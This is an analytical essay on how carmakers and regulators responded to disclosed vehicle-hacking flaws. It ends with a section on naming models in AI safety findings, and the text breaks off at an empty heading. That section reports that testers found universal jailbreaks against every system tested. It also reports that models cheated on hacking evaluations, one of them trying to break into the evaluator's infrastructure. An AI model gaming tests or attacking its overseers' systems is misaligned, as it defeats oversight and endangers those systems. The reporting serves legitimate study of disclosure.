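Fiat Chrysler released its patch five days before the story, so it can't have been reacting to the coverage. The approaching talk most likely explains the timing, especially since the company had been closing the port on new cars for a year without offering the same protection to existing owners. It is also possible that the engineers finished the last of several improvements that month and the company wanted to release them together.

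Fiat Chrysler may also have known that the story was coming, since reporters normally ask for comment before they publish. If so, it was responding to expected publicity as well as to the conference date. The two are hard to separate, since the company was worried about the attention a Black Hat talk would draw.

The deadline did not lead FCA to warn owners frankly. On the day of the release, the company told customers that the software offered "improved vehicle electronic security and communications system enhancements". It compared the update with those for smartphones and mentioned other changes that would add to owners' "convenience and enjoyment". FCA also referred to unauthorised access to vehicle systems and planned to send owners letters about the importance of the update, but an owner who read the notice would not have guessed that a stranger could interfere with the brakes.

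It is harder to tell what prompted NHTSA to request a recall. The agency spoke to the company on 15 and 17 July, received the researchers' report on 20 July and asked for the recall on 21 July, the day of the story. It had known of the company's milder plan for six days by then, which suggests that the report, the story or both changed its mind. NHTSA's published reasons mention the coming publication but not the magazine, while Claims Journal attributes the change to the public demonstration.

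The story probably had more influence on Sprint's block, because Sprint tested it the next day, but the effect may still have been modest. The talk was 15 days after the story, and Sprint needed only two days to test the block and extend it across the country. If the companies already planned to close the route before the talk, the story brought the block forward by about two weeks at most. If they had no such plan, the story mattered far more, because without it the method would have become public while strangers could still reach the cars.

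The deadline therefore mostly explains the patch and Fiat Chrysler's first call to NHTSA. The story probably hastened the block and helped turn a quiet software update into a recall, with formal notices to owners and reports to the regulator. Without it, more owners would probably have ignored the update, though nobody can say how many.

The university team presented its papers at academic conferences in May 2010 and August 2011. Those dates put little pressure on GM because it could expect that neither presentation would reveal its name to customers or give attackers a working method. GM did try its network block in 2011, the year of the second paper, and publication may have contributed to that decision. When the block failed, GM faced no later publication date.

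## Showing danger on a public road

The rest of the usual explanation is that people could see the danger in the Jeep attack. In 2016 the Pwnie Awards, the security community's half-joking annual prizes, named it the "Best Junk or Stunt Hack". According to the Pwnie Awards' *Remotely Killing a Jeep on the Highway* (2016), the university papers "just lacked sufficient… Andy Greenberg freaking out". Greenberg, a writer for the magazine Wired, was driving the Jeep. Two earlier films, each with a reporter driving, help test whether the joke is right.

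### The drive on Interstate 64

Miller and Valasek attacked the Jeep from a couch miles away. Greenberg knew the attack was coming, but not what they would do to the car. He told PBS News Hour that they had simply told him to drive onto the highway. Miller advised him not to panic, whatever happened.

The hackers began with nuisances. Cold air blasted from the vents, the radio switched to a hip-hop station at full volume, and the volume knob did nothing. The wipers came on and washer fluid blurred the view. Then, at about 70 mph, the accelerator stopped working. Greenberg pressed the pedal and the engine revved, but the Jeep lost half its speed and slowed to a crawl, according to GBH. He had just reached a long overpass with no shoulder. Cars honked and passed him while a large truck came up from behind. He rolled down an exit ramp and regained control by switching the ignition off and on.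 Levin (2015), in *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack*, identifies the road as Interstate 64, near St. Louis.

These details help explain how the Jeep lost power at a speed where the documented engine shutdown did not work. Many reports, including the PBS narration, said the hackers killed the engine, but it was still revving. Greenberg said they "cut the transmission". Valasek and Miller list the transmission's control unit on the same network as the brakes, but their paper gives no message for attacking it, so readers can't check the pair's most famous attack.

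Greenberg took the Jeep from the public road to an empty lot, where the researchers disabled the brakes at low speed and the car slid into a ditch, according to Schneier on Security's *Remotely Hacking a Car While It's Driving* (2015). The researchers could turn the steering wheel only while the car was in reverse.

The FBI and NHTSA's later public warning lists the low-speed attacks on the engine, brakes and steering, but not the loss of drive at highway speed. The regulator's published case for the recall therefore rested on what the pair could do in a parking lot. The interstate demonstration made the story frightening but added little to that case.

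The university team did something more dangerous in 2010 when it disabled a moving car's brakes, but it had the runway to itself and the driver could end the attack by pulling a cord. Miller and Valasek cut the Jeep's transmission on a public road without knowing that stretch had no shoulder, according to Greenberg. The university team also filmed its tests, but its driver was a fellow researcher rather than a reporter who would write about the experience.

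### The Ford and the Toyota in 2013

Greenberg had already driven a car under attack in 2013, when Miller and Valasek hacked a Ford from a laptop wired into it, as Levin notes. The pair also attacked a Toyota Prius and said they could make it brake suddenly at 80 mph, jerk its steering wheel or accelerate, according to The Herald. Krisher (2013) reported in *Hackers find weaknesses in car computer systems* that they could also shut down the engine.

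Forbes and NBC's *Today* featured the work shown in the films, and WFDD reported that it had caught the attention of millions. According to Malwarebytes' *More on Subverting Automotive Computing Systems* (2013), the research also damaged the back of Miller's garage and eventually left the Prius inoperable, after several visits to puzzled Toyota technicians.

Ford told *Today* that the attack was a "highly aggressive direct physical manipulation of one vehicle" and posed no risk to customers. Toyota said an attacker would have to sit in the car, take apart some of the instrument panel and wire in a computer, "all of which would be obvious". But according to a copy of the Forbes report posted by Mercier, Ford told Forbes that it took hackers "very seriously", and Toyota said its engineers tested its cars against wireless attacks.

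This demonstration lacked a way into the cars from outside, which let both companies describe a frightening film as irrelevant to their customers. By the logic of the Pwnie joke, it should have worked, because it had the same two hackers and reporter as the Jeep demonstration, named cars and national television. Sudden braking at 80 mph is arguably worse than the gradual loss of power that Greenberg suffered on the interstate.

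The 2013 work had some effect in Washington. Senator Markey wrote to carmakers that December asking about their security, and his 2015 report on their answers, *Tracking & Hacking*, describes the wired attacks. The report helped lead to the SPY Car bill, so the film may have contributed to political interest without leading to a repair.

### The taped-over Impala on *60 Minutes*

The university team's attack also appeared on television, on *60 Minutes*, in February 2015. Koscher ran the attack from a laptop, according to the University of Washington's *Watch UW CSE and DARPA hack a car driven by 60 Minutes’* (2015). Lesley Stahl, a correspondent for the programme, drove the car with Kathleen Fisher of DARPA beside her.

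The transcript in CBS News' *DARPA* (2015) shows the attack escalating much as it later did in the Jeep. A greeting to Stahl appeared on the dashboard, then washer fluid hit the windscreen and the horn sounded. The hackers slammed on the brakes and stopped the car. On the next lap, Fisher asked Stahl to stop at a row of traffic cones, but the brakes didn't work and she drove through the cones. "Oh, my word. That is frightening," she said.

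The broadcast joined the two results that the university papers had shown only separately. The attackers dialled the car, played it a series of tones and then took away a driver's brakes. (UC San Diego's *UW-UCSD Project Demonstrates Wireless Car Hacking for TV Newsmagazine* (2015) says Stahl lost the steering too, but the transcript shows no such attack and the team's papers describe none.)

CBS had agreed to hide the car's make and model, so masking tape covered the badges. The producers also removed the names of both universities. About a day later, Jalopnik identified the car in the headline *DARPA Hacks GM's OnStar To Remote Control A Chevrolet Impala*, and GM confirmed it. But Autoblog (2015) told readers that "This isn't about GM or Onstar" and that hackers could get into cars of all kinds. The university team had wanted to send that message since 2010. It was fair, but it also meant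 that no one company had to answer for the problem.

GM said it had a solution, and it issued no recall. Markey's report on carmakers' security came out the next day, but his staff must have written it before the broadcast. There is no sign that NHTSA asked GM for anything.

GM had begun its over-the-air update before the broadcast, so there was less left for publicity to achieve. The broadcast is therefore weak evidence that vivid danger achieves nothing without a prominent name. A DARPA official told Fox News that the demonstration was filmed only weeks before the broadcast, but UC San Diego dates the filming to August 2014, about three months before the update began. The university's date is probably the better one, because its researchers helped to build the demonstration and its account gives a specific month. If so, the film is not evidence that GM's update had failed to reach the car.

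| Demonstration | Driver | Attack from outside the car | Maker known to the public | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway, 2010 | Researcher | No | No | GM tried a network block in 2011, which failed |
| Ford and Toyota, 2013 | Reporter | No | Yes | Both makers played down the risk |
| Impala on *60 Minutes*, February 2015 | Reporter | Yes | Within about a day | GM said it had a fix; no recall |
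| Jeep, July 2015 | Reporter | Yes | Yes, from the start | Network block within two days, recall within three |

The Jeep story was the only one of the four that combined a remote attack with a maker named from the start, and the only one in which a reporter lost power in highway traffic. The method was also about to become public. The four cases differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the highway. But they are evidence against the simple version of the Pwnie theory, because a startled reporter was not enough in 2013 or in February 2015.

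### What experiments on vividness found

Psychologists call information vivid when it is concrete, emotionally interesting and easy to picture. Most people expect vivid information to persuade better than dull information. Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the existing experiments in *Stalking the Elusive "Vividness" Effect* (1982) and found little support for that belief. In a typical experiment, one group received a message in plain form and another received the same message with colourful language, photographs or film. The two groups' opinions afterwards usually did not differ.

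Case histories tended to influence people more than statistics did. Taylor and Thompson doubted that vividness was the reason, since people often neglect statistics even when the alternative is not especially vivid. They also noted that the experiments were limited because participants in a laboratory have to attend to whatever the experimenter provides, while messages elsewhere compete for attention. Vividness might therefore matter mainly by getting a message noticed.

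This distinction fits the car cases fairly well. Owners and legislators needed a film to notice the problem, but GM, Fiat Chrysler and NHTSA didn't, because they had all received private reports. If the highway drive had an effect of its own, it more likely came from reaching new people than from convincing engineers who had already read the findings.

Research on the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to one particular person than to many anonymous ones, looks more promising at first. In *Sympathy and Callousness* (2007), Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then asked them to donate to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. Those who read statistics about hunger gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. On this evidence, one frightened driver should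 move people more than an estimate of several hundred thousand vulnerable cars, and adding the estimate might even weaken the driver's story.

Later work has been much less encouraging. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley combined 41 tests in *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (2016) and found a tiny average correlation of 0.05. At that size, a randomly chosen person who saw an identified victim would be more generous than one who did not about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. The effect was clearest for a photograph of a single child in poverty.

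Field evidence is also weak. *The Identifiable Victim Effect in Charitable Giving* (2014), by Tom Hertel Lesner and Ole Dahl Rasmussen, reports an experiment in which appeals went to 25,797 previous donors of a charity, and the letter about one person did not raise significantly more money. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (2023), by Maximilian Maier, Yik Chun Wong and Gilad Feldman, repeated parts of the Rokia study with 1,004 people and found no effect.

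Greenberg was also an unusual victim, an adult who had volunteered and came to no harm. None of these experiments measured whether a company repairs a product or a regulator asks for a recall, so they can't rule out an effect of the Jeep film. But researchers have had trouble finding an effect of showing a human face even in charitable giving, so it isn't obvious that showing Greenberg's moved Fiat Chrysler.

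### Events that focus attention

Political scientists have studied a process closer to the one in July 2015. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He argued that government acts when officials see a problem, somebody has a solution ready, and the political mood allows it, all at the same time. A crash or a disaster can draw attention to the problem, and Kingdon found that such events mattered more often in transport than in health. But they were rarely enough on their own, and usually reinforced a worry that officials already had.

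Thomas Birkland developed the idea of a focusing event in *After Disaster* (1997), which followed news coverage and congressional debate after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He defines it as an event that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse could follow, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Officials and companies therefore cannot first settle among themselves how serious the problem is.

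The university team's private disclosure gave GM and NHTSA that chance for years. NHTSA had known about the Jeep flaw for less than a week when the public heard of it. The story therefore comes much closer to Birkland's definition than the 2010 and 2011 papers do, although nobody had been hurt.

Birkland also found that similar disasters had different political effects depending on who was ready to use them. Scientists and engineers had organised to press for better earthquake policy, but no comparable group existed for hurricanes. By July 2015, university researchers had studied car security, engineers were drafting a guidebook on it and a senator had a bill. This may help explain why a demonstration that injured nobody got so much attention. If so, the earlier papers deserve some credit for the reaction to the Jeep.

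But focusing events often fail to change the law. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska did lead Congress to end a long deadlock and pass the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. The SPY Car bill was introduced the day the Jeep story came out but never became law, perhaps because a Jeep in a Missouri ditch was not a serious enough disaster. Research on focusing events also can't measure the effect of the Jeep drive, because it compares a few very different events and has no control group.

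### The drivers who had not agreed to take part

Greenberg had consented to the demonstration without knowing what it would involve, but the people in the cars behind him had not consented at all. Hackett (2015), in *Wired Jeep hack*, collected complaints that followed within a day. The website Fusion called the demonstration "a really, really dumb stunt", a local critic said it had taken place on one of the area's most dangerous highways, and one viewer apparently called the police. A reader of Schneier on Security wanted charges of reckless endangerment.

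Miller said in the film that they had carried out the demonstration "in as safe a way as we could". Hackett disagreed, since a deserted parking lot or a test track would have been safer. When PBS News Hour asked Greenberg whether the highway had been the smartest choice, he answered, "In retrospect, maybe not." He thought all three of them might have picked a closed course if they had known how the drive would go. But he also said that nobody was hurt and that it was important to show how scary such an attack could be.

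The risk has to be judged by what the researchers knew when they cut the transmission, since the absence of injuries reveals little about it. A truck at 65 mph gains about 27 metres every second on a car moving at 5 mph. A truck driver 200 metres back would have seven or eight seconds to notice and react. That is usually enough time, but the researchers would be relying on a stranger to pay attention.

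The security researcher Robert Graham gave the best defence of the Jeep demonstration. In Errata Security's *Infosec's inability to quantify risk* (2015), he argued that cars lose power on highways all the time and seldom cause accidents. His own badly maintained Volkswagen used to lose power when he was at college, and he thought this had put people at more risk than the Jeep did. He added that the critics endangered other drivers every day by commuting, and for a less worthy purpose.

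Graham is probably right that the chance of a serious crash was small, but he gives no figure for it, even though his article criticises others for not quantifying risk. One reader pointed out that a car stopped at the roadside may have a flat tyre or an overheated engine, and may not have lost power in a traffic lane. Another wrote that other people, not the hackers, faced the consequences of a bad estimate.

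Graham himself raises the stronger objection. He says the pair "went too far", because renting a track for a few hours would have cost less than the reporter's plane ticket. A track demonstration would have kept most of the research's benefits. Owners would still have learned that their cars were vulnerable, and Fiat Chrysler would still have faced a remote attack on a named car. The highway drive should therefore be compared with a track demonstration, not with no research at all. Even a small risk to strangers would be justified only if the traffic itself added something worthwhile.

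The case for using the interstate is weak. A Jeep stranded in front of a truck is more alarming than a car rolling through cones, and the story might have spread less widely without the truck. But no evidence shows that the recall depended on it, and the *60 Minutes* demonstration had frightened its driver without involving anyone else.

### Whether the stunt hid the message

Hackett also worried that an argument about the researchers' conduct would distract from their findings. His article stressed that carmakers were selling connected cars with poor security, and that Fiat Chrysler was leaving owners to install the patch themselves. "There is no recall," he wrote on 22 July. Fiat Chrysler announced one two days later, so the quarrel did not prevent the outcome he wanted.

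Some people missed the point or refused to believe the story. One reader of Schneier on Security thought it sounded "fishy", and another suspected a hoax. People had similar doubts about the *60 Minutes* film. Jalopnik remarked on the programme's poor track record, and GM said it was not sure whether DARPA had modified the car's software. GM had some reason to ask, because in 1993 NBC had to apologise after its programme *Dateline* showed a GM pickup catching fire in a crash without telling viewers that the crew had fitted igniters. Viewers of a staged demonstration will wonder how much the staging contributed, and the answer has to be available. Miller and Valasek published a long technical paper nearly three weeks after the story, which answered most such doubts, though not the one about the transmission.

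Experiments give this worry some support. In *Vividness Can Undermine the Persuasiveness of Messages* (1993), Kurt Frey and Alice Eagly found that people who came across a message in passing remembered the vivid version less well than the plain one and found it less persuasive. When people had to pay close attention, the two versions did equally well. In *Figural Vividness and Persuasion* (2011), Rosanna Guadagno, Kelton Rhoads and Brad Sagarin found that vivid detail helped when it illustrated the main point of a strong argument, but not when it was used for background material.

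The Jeep film only partly met that standard. The dead brake pedal and the Jeep in the ditch illustrated the main point exactly, but some viewers remembered the irrelevant footage of the two hackers enjoying themselves on a couch. A commenter on Errata Security who admired the research complained that the film made the pair look like Beavis and Butthead, the sniggering cartoon teenagers, and feared that it would turn people against car hackers.

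Miller had hoped that the publicity, more than 300 pages of papers and a set of free tools would bring many more researchers into the field. In 2019 he called the demonstration "not a complete success" because only one group, Keen Security Lab in China, seemed to have produced similar work.

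## Other explanations for the difference

Some differences between the two cases were unrelated to how the researchers presented their findings. Fiat Chrysler could repair its cars more easily in 2015 than GM could in 2010. It also faced a regulator that had spent more than a year under criticism for missing a deadly defect.

### Whether the companies could repair their cars

In 2010, GM had no security staff for its cars and no easy way to update its OnStar units, and it had just been through bankruptcy, as emptywheel points out. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler had a patch that owners could install and a carrier that could block the attack. If these circumstances explain the difference, GM would have been slow to act even if the university team had named the Impala.

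GAO's interviews give this explanation some support. One carmaker said it did not yet send updates over the air because it would have to hire staff and build new computer systems to keep the updates from giving attackers another way in. Of the 32 interviewees, 13 named the industry's lack of security expertise as a challenge, and 13 named cost. A company starting from nothing in 2010 would have needed time to solve these problems.

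However, in 2014 GM updated the same OnStar units that it could not update in 2010. The obstacle was therefore unfinished engineering work, which GM might have done sooner if it had felt more urgency.

Fiat Chrysler's own history is a better test of this explanation, because the company, the flaw and the cars stay the same. The company closed the open port on new cars a year before it offered a remedy to existing owners. Some of that wait may have been necessary, since the software for older cars included later improvements. But being able to make a repair was not enough to get the company to fix the older cars, which it left alone until two outsiders had arranged to give a talk.

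The growth in connected cars explains less of the difference. GM had sold cars with OnStar since 1996 (Korosec, 2015, *White hat hacker*), and millions of vehicles had the vulnerable generation of OnStar units by the time the university team found the flaw, probably more than the 1.4 million that Fiat Chrysler recalled.

By July 2015, the industry had also had five years to learn from the university papers. Few of the resulting improvements had reached cars, but carmakers and NHTSA had more people who could understand the Jeep findings.

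### A regulator under pressure

In February 2014, GM began recalling Chevrolet Cobalts and other small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of "run", shutting off the engine and disabling the power steering, power brakes and air bags. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) records that GM first reported 619,122 vehicles and had raised the total to 2,190,934 by the end of March. By June 2015 the total was 8.7 million, and GM's compensation fund had approved claims for more than 110 deaths.

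NHTSA had missed the defect for years. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA’s Efforts* (2015) found that the agency had received data on the switch as early as 2003. In 2007, two NHTSA employees reviewed a state trooper's report that identified the switch as a possible cause of air-bag failure in a fatal crash, but neither noted the link. The defects office received about 330 complaints a day and set aside about 90 per cent of them after a quick screening.

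NHTSA considered the air-bag failures again in 2010 and again decided it lacked the data to open an investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2014). The university team told the agency about OnStar that same year. NHTSA was unlikely to demand a recall over a security flaw that nobody had exploited when it had not investigated a defect that was already killing people.

When GAO asked NHTSA why it had requested a recall for the Jeep but not for GM's cars, officials could not confirm the reason because staff had changed since 2011. They noted that Miller and Valasek planned to publish more detail than the university team had. That explanation is less certain because the officials who offered it may not have been involved in the earlier decision. NHTSA also had no written test for when a hackable flaw counts as a safety defect and was still drafting one in November 2015,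 so its officials had a lot of discretion.

GM signed the consent order in May 2014 and paid a $35 million penalty, the legal maximum. For the next year, it had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue it was considering in cars already on the road. It also could not use the lack of a remedy as a reason to delay a recall decision. GM began its OnStar update six months after signing the order. Emptywheel argues that the pressure over recalls made GM look harder for a way to update the old units, and the timing is consistent with that. But no public record shows that GM listed the OnStar flaw or regarded it as a safety issue.

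NHTSA then turned to Fiat Chrysler, announcing a public hearing on 18 May 2015 (U.S. Department of Transportation, *U.S. DOT Announces Fiat Chrysler Public Hearing and Issues Special Order*, 2015). The Inspector General's report came out on 18 June, so the dates don't quite support Law360's (2015) description of the agency's action as a quick response to the Inspector General's criticism, although NHTSA did know that the audit was under way. In *NHTSA Enforcement Action*, Transportation Secretary Foxx (2015) said that he wanted "a much more muscular agency" and that NHTSA had collected more in fines in 2014 than in its entire earlier history.

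At the hearing on 2 July, NHTSA presented its case on 23 recalls covering more than 11 million vehicles. Fiat Chrysler later admitted that it had failed to provide timely remedies and to notify owners, dealers and NHTSA properly, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *U.S. DOT announces Fiat Chrysler enforcement action* (2015). The company would owe $15 million of the $105 million penalty only if an independent monitor found further violations.

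The consent order that settled NHTSA's investigation of 23 Fiat Chrysler recall campaigns is dated 24 July 2015 (Fiat Chrysler Automobiles, *FCA US reaches consensual resolution of NHTSA investigation on 23 recall campaigns*, 2015). The company announced the Jeep recall on the same day. When NHTSA asked for that recall on 21 July, Fiat Chrysler must have been close to settling a case about its poor handling of recalls, so it was a bad time to refuse another one. This is probably the best explanation of why the company agreed within two days while denying that the cars had a defect.

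The hearing may also explain why Fiat Chrysler called NHTSA about the Jeep on 15 July. The agency had accused the company of poor notification less than two weeks earlier, which weakens the call as evidence that the Black Hat deadline had an effect.

Regulatory pressure can't explain the whole response, though. NHTSA heard about Fiat Chrysler's plan for a service bulletin on 15 July, during its case against the company, but did not ask for a recall until the story appeared six days later. The agency was already under pressure in February 2015, when *60 Minutes* showed an Impala losing its brakes, and there is no sign that it asked GM for a recall then.

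NHTSA also re-created the Jeep attack at its test centre and found that Fiat Chrysler's first measures had not worked, according to GAO. If the agency had done the same for the Impala in 2011, it might have discovered that GM's network block had failed.

### BMW, Tesla and the OnStar app

Three other cases from 2015 show how carmakers responded when they could update their products remotely.

ADAC, Germany's automobile club, found a flaw in BMW's ConnectedDrive service by accident. The club had hired an expert to see what data the cars sent to BMW, because it worried independent garages were losing business. The expert found that, after some preparation, an attacker could open the doors by mobile phone within minutes, track the car and read its owner's emails. ADAC's *BMW Connected Drive security loopholes* (2015) gives BMW's count of 2.2 million affected vehicles, including Minis and Rolls-Royces.

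ADAC discovered the flaw in the summer of 2014, according to MyBroadband's *BMW fixes ConnectedDrive security flaw* (2015), and held back its findings until BMW could fix it. New cars were safe from 9 December, and BMW expected to have updated most of the others by 31 January 2015. ADAC published its findings on 30 January. The process took about half a year and involved no film or danger to a driver.

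BMW's repair was fairly simple because it only had to turn on encryption that the cars already used for other services, the company's spokesman El-Sherif explained in *BMW Group ConnectedDrive increases data security*. The update could not reach cars that were parked underground or had disconnected batteries, so ADAC told those owners to check with BMW. The case shows that a carmaker can act quickly before the public knows about a flaw. But BMW was dealing with a large consumer organisation that intended to publish, whereas GM was dealing with researchers who had promised not to name it.

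Kevin Mahaffey of the security company Lookout and Marc Rogers of CloudFlare began the Tesla attack by connecting a laptop to a Model S with a cable and using it to impersonate the car to Tesla's servers. They used the information the servers returned to take over the car's computers and install a way to control it remotely. Infosecurity Magazine's *#BlackHat* (2015) reports that they found six flaws and could brake the car below 5 mph or shift it into neutral at higher speeds. In their film, Mahaffey drives slowly through a car park until Rogers stops the car from an iPhone.

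The two men emailed Tesla, which invited them to a meeting. Tesla sent a patch over the air in the week of their August talk, before they published, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Model S hack marks third incident in two weeks*. The update went to all Model S customers. Tesla's technology chief told NPR that the company had built its update system mainly to deliver features such as music and maps, and that security was a side benefit, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's copy of the NPR story, *Tesla Model S Can Be Hacked, And Fixed* (2015). Tesla sent another patch in September 2016 after Chinese researchers found more flaws, according to Fortune's *Tesla Fixes Security Bugs After Claims of Model S ‘White Hat’ Hack* (2016).

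Samy Kamkar's attack on GM's RemoteLink app is the clearest example of publicity speeding up a repair. People had downloaded the app more than 3 million times. When Kamkar posted his video on 30 July 2015, a GM spokesman told Reuters, in a report published in Insurance Journal, that an update was "days away" and that a real attack was unlikely. NHTSA contacted GM and suggested disabling the app until customers had updated it.

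Within hours of the video, GM changed its servers and protected users of Android, BlackBerry and Windows phones, according to MacSurfer (2015). Kamkar then showed publicly that iPhone users were still vulnerable. One day later, on 31 July, GM released the app update, which had previously been days away, and Kamkar confirmed that it worked.

### What the cases rule out

Comparing cases can test the claims that naming the maker is enough to produce a quick repair and that it is required for one. A single named maker that repaired slowly would disprove the first claim, and a single anonymous maker that repaired quickly would disprove the second.

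In the table, "ready fix" means that the maker already had a way to get new software to products it had sold.

| Case | Remote entry | Maker named | Danger shown | Method or date published | Ready fix | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM Impala, 2010–2011 | Yes, from 2011 | No | On a closed runway | Method in outline | No | Block failed; working update began in late 2014 |
| Toyota and Ford, 2013 | No | Yes | Yes | Full method | None offered | Both played down the risk |
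| BMW, January 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Held until the repair | Yes | Repaired in about half a year |
| Impala on *60 Minutes*, February 2015 | Yes | Within about a day | Yes | No | Update already begun | No recall |
| Jeep, July 2015 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Date, then full method | Yes, by USB stick | Patch in nine months; recall within three days of the story |
| GM's RemoteLink app, July 2015 | Yes | Yes | No | Date | Yes | Repaired in under two weeks |
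| Tesla, August 2015 | Only after wired access | Yes | At low speed | Date, then details | Yes | Patch sent before publication |
| Metromile's plug-in devices, August 2015 | Yes | Yes | At low speed | Most of the method | Yes | All updated, by its own account |
| Mobile Devices' plug-in devices, August 2015 | Yes | Yes | At low speed | Most of the method | Only if customers installed it | Update issued; some devices probably missed |
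| Jeep, 2016 | No | Yes | Yes, at speed | Conference talk | None offered | Maker relied on its 2015 repairs |

Suppose a quick repair means that a working fix reached owners within a year of the first private warning. BMW, Fiat Chrysler and GM's app staff achieved this when outsiders reported flaws to them. Tesla and Metromile very probably did too, though the dates of their first warnings are not public. On that definition, several simple explanations fail:

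- Naming the maker is not enough. Miller and Valasek named Toyota and Ford in 2013, and neither company announced a repair.
- An academic venue does not prevent a quick repair, since the researchers who hacked Metromile's devices presented their work at a university-style workshop.
- Visible danger is neither enough nor required. It failed to move Toyota and Ford, and BMW acted without it.
- Publishing the full method is not enough either, as the Toyota and Ford case also shows. BMW's repair came before ADAC published anything.
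- Remote entry did not make GM fast in 2011, and Tesla was fast even though its attackers had to start with a cable.

Every quick repair involved a maker that was named and already had a way to deliver the fix, so both remain possible requirements. The only anonymous maker, GM in 2010–2011, also lacked a way to deliver a fix, so the table can't separate the two explanations. Having a way to deliver a fix also depends partly on the company's own effort, so GM's lack of one may reflect how little it was doing about the problem.

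The table has only one recall, so it can't show what a recall requires. Remote entry, visible danger and a maker named within a day were not enough to cause one, since the *60 Minutes* demonstration had all three and GM issued no recall. Only the Jeep case combined remote control over the brakes and steering, a maker named from the start, an upcoming publication, a regulator already pursuing that maker, and a repair that required owners to act.

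Recalls are a poor measure of how far a company was moved because they also depend on whether owners need to act. BMW and Tesla could repair cars over the air, so they had less need to bring owners in or mail them anything. ADAC called BMW's update the first "digital recall". Fiat Chrysler's response looks bigger partly because its cars were harder to repair.

The cost of the recall may still have influenced other carmakers. Savage put it at about a quarter of a billion dollars and said it "woke everyone up", according to The Register's *Stop the music! Booby-trapped song carjacked vehicles*. That is about $176 per recalled vehicle, which seems high for a software update that many owners could install themselves. The true cost may be lower, but even a fraction of Savage's estimate would give a carmaker a reason to invest in remote updates.

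Having only ten rows also limits which explanations the table can rule out. One counterexample shows that a cause doesn't always work, but the cause may still help often. If naming a maker raised the chance of a quick repair from 40 to 80 per cent, one in five named makers would still be slow. The table's five features can also combine in 32 ways, so most combinations don't appear in its ten rows.

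The cases aren't independent either. GM appears in three of them, Miller and Valasek carried out three, and members of the university team worked on four. Carmakers finished every quick repair in 2015, when they had more security staff and faced a stricter American regulator. The three repairs that came after the Jeep story may have been faster partly because of it. To isolate the effect of naming the carmaker, a researcher would need many similar flaws from the same years, some with the maker named and some without.

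The table also leaves out flaws that researchers reported privately and makers fixed without publicity, which would be the most useful for judging private disclosure. Neither side has much reason to tell anyone about them. Private warnings are more likely to become public when they go badly, as the warning to GM did, so private disclosure may work better than these cases suggest.

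## Naming the model and the developer in AI findings

The public learned of the flaws in the Impala and the Jeep from outsiders. By contrast, the company that built an AI model often discovers and announces the misbehaviour itself, so it also decides how much identifying detail to include. Outside evaluators, government institutes and academics also publish findings, but they vary in how free they are to name the model.

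### Who decides whether to name a model

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card that describes what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Some developers also publish risk reports, which judge how dangerous their models are. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rated the overall risk as very low but admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. In the system card for a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic described the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, another Claude model.

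The developer chooses which of its models to name in these documents. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report calls two internal models only Model 1 and Model 2. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Hiding the names of internal models barely affects customers, who can't use those models, but it makes it harder for outsiders to connect one report with the next.

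Anyone who can buy access to a released model can test it and publish its name. To study an unreleased model or a company's internal records, an outside evaluator such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, needs the developer's permission, and the terms may limit what it can publish. Academic researchers mostly test released models and normally give the exact version, because nobody could repeat the test without it. Developers sometimes name their competitors' models too, as Anthropic did in its 2025 blackmail experiment on 16 models from several companies.

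The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, decides for itself what to name in its reports, but it relies on developers for early access. In some published results it hid every model's identity, and in others it named the model that performed worst.

### AISI's anonymous results

For its first two years, AISI mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that developers used the findings to strengthen their models' safeguards. This was private disclosure, much like the university team's meetings with GM.

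In December 2025 AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, an overview of its tests on more than 30 systems. The report's comparisons of safeguards identify models only by labels such as "Model B". AISI explained that it wanted to show broad trends, not to "benchmark or compare specific models or developers".

The results would have interested anyone choosing between those developers. AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to answer many kinds of harmful request that it should refuse, and found one for every system they tested. For one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a jailbreak that was already public. For another, experts needed more than seven hours and had to invent a new method. The two systems were released six months apart.

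AISI presented this 40-fold difference as an example of progress. But without the names, a reader can't tell whether one company improved its safeguards or the later system came from a more careful company. Both are plausible, because AISI also found that some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours to break.

AISI's data also suggest that outside pressure could improve safeguards. AISI compared models' general ability with their resistance to attack in a public competition and found almost no relationship (R² = 0.097, so ability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation). It concluded that the strength of safeguards depended mostly on the effort and money a company put into them. Customers or reporters can push a company to spend more if they know which company is falling short.

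The press had no company to question. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* led with the good news, and no developer appears to have announced a repair in response to the report. The developers already had AISI's findings, so they may have made repairs privately, but outsiders can't tell whether they did, as with GM in 2010.

In 2026 AISI named most of the models it tested but left out the name readers would probably most want. Its paper *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI counted a model as cheating if it broke the rules or went outside the limits of the task, for example by searching the internet for the answer. Every model it tested for this tried to cheat some of the time.

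In the worst case, AISI had accidentally set an impossible task. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. It did not name the model, so The Decoder could report only that "one tested model" had gone further than the rest.

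### What followed a named report

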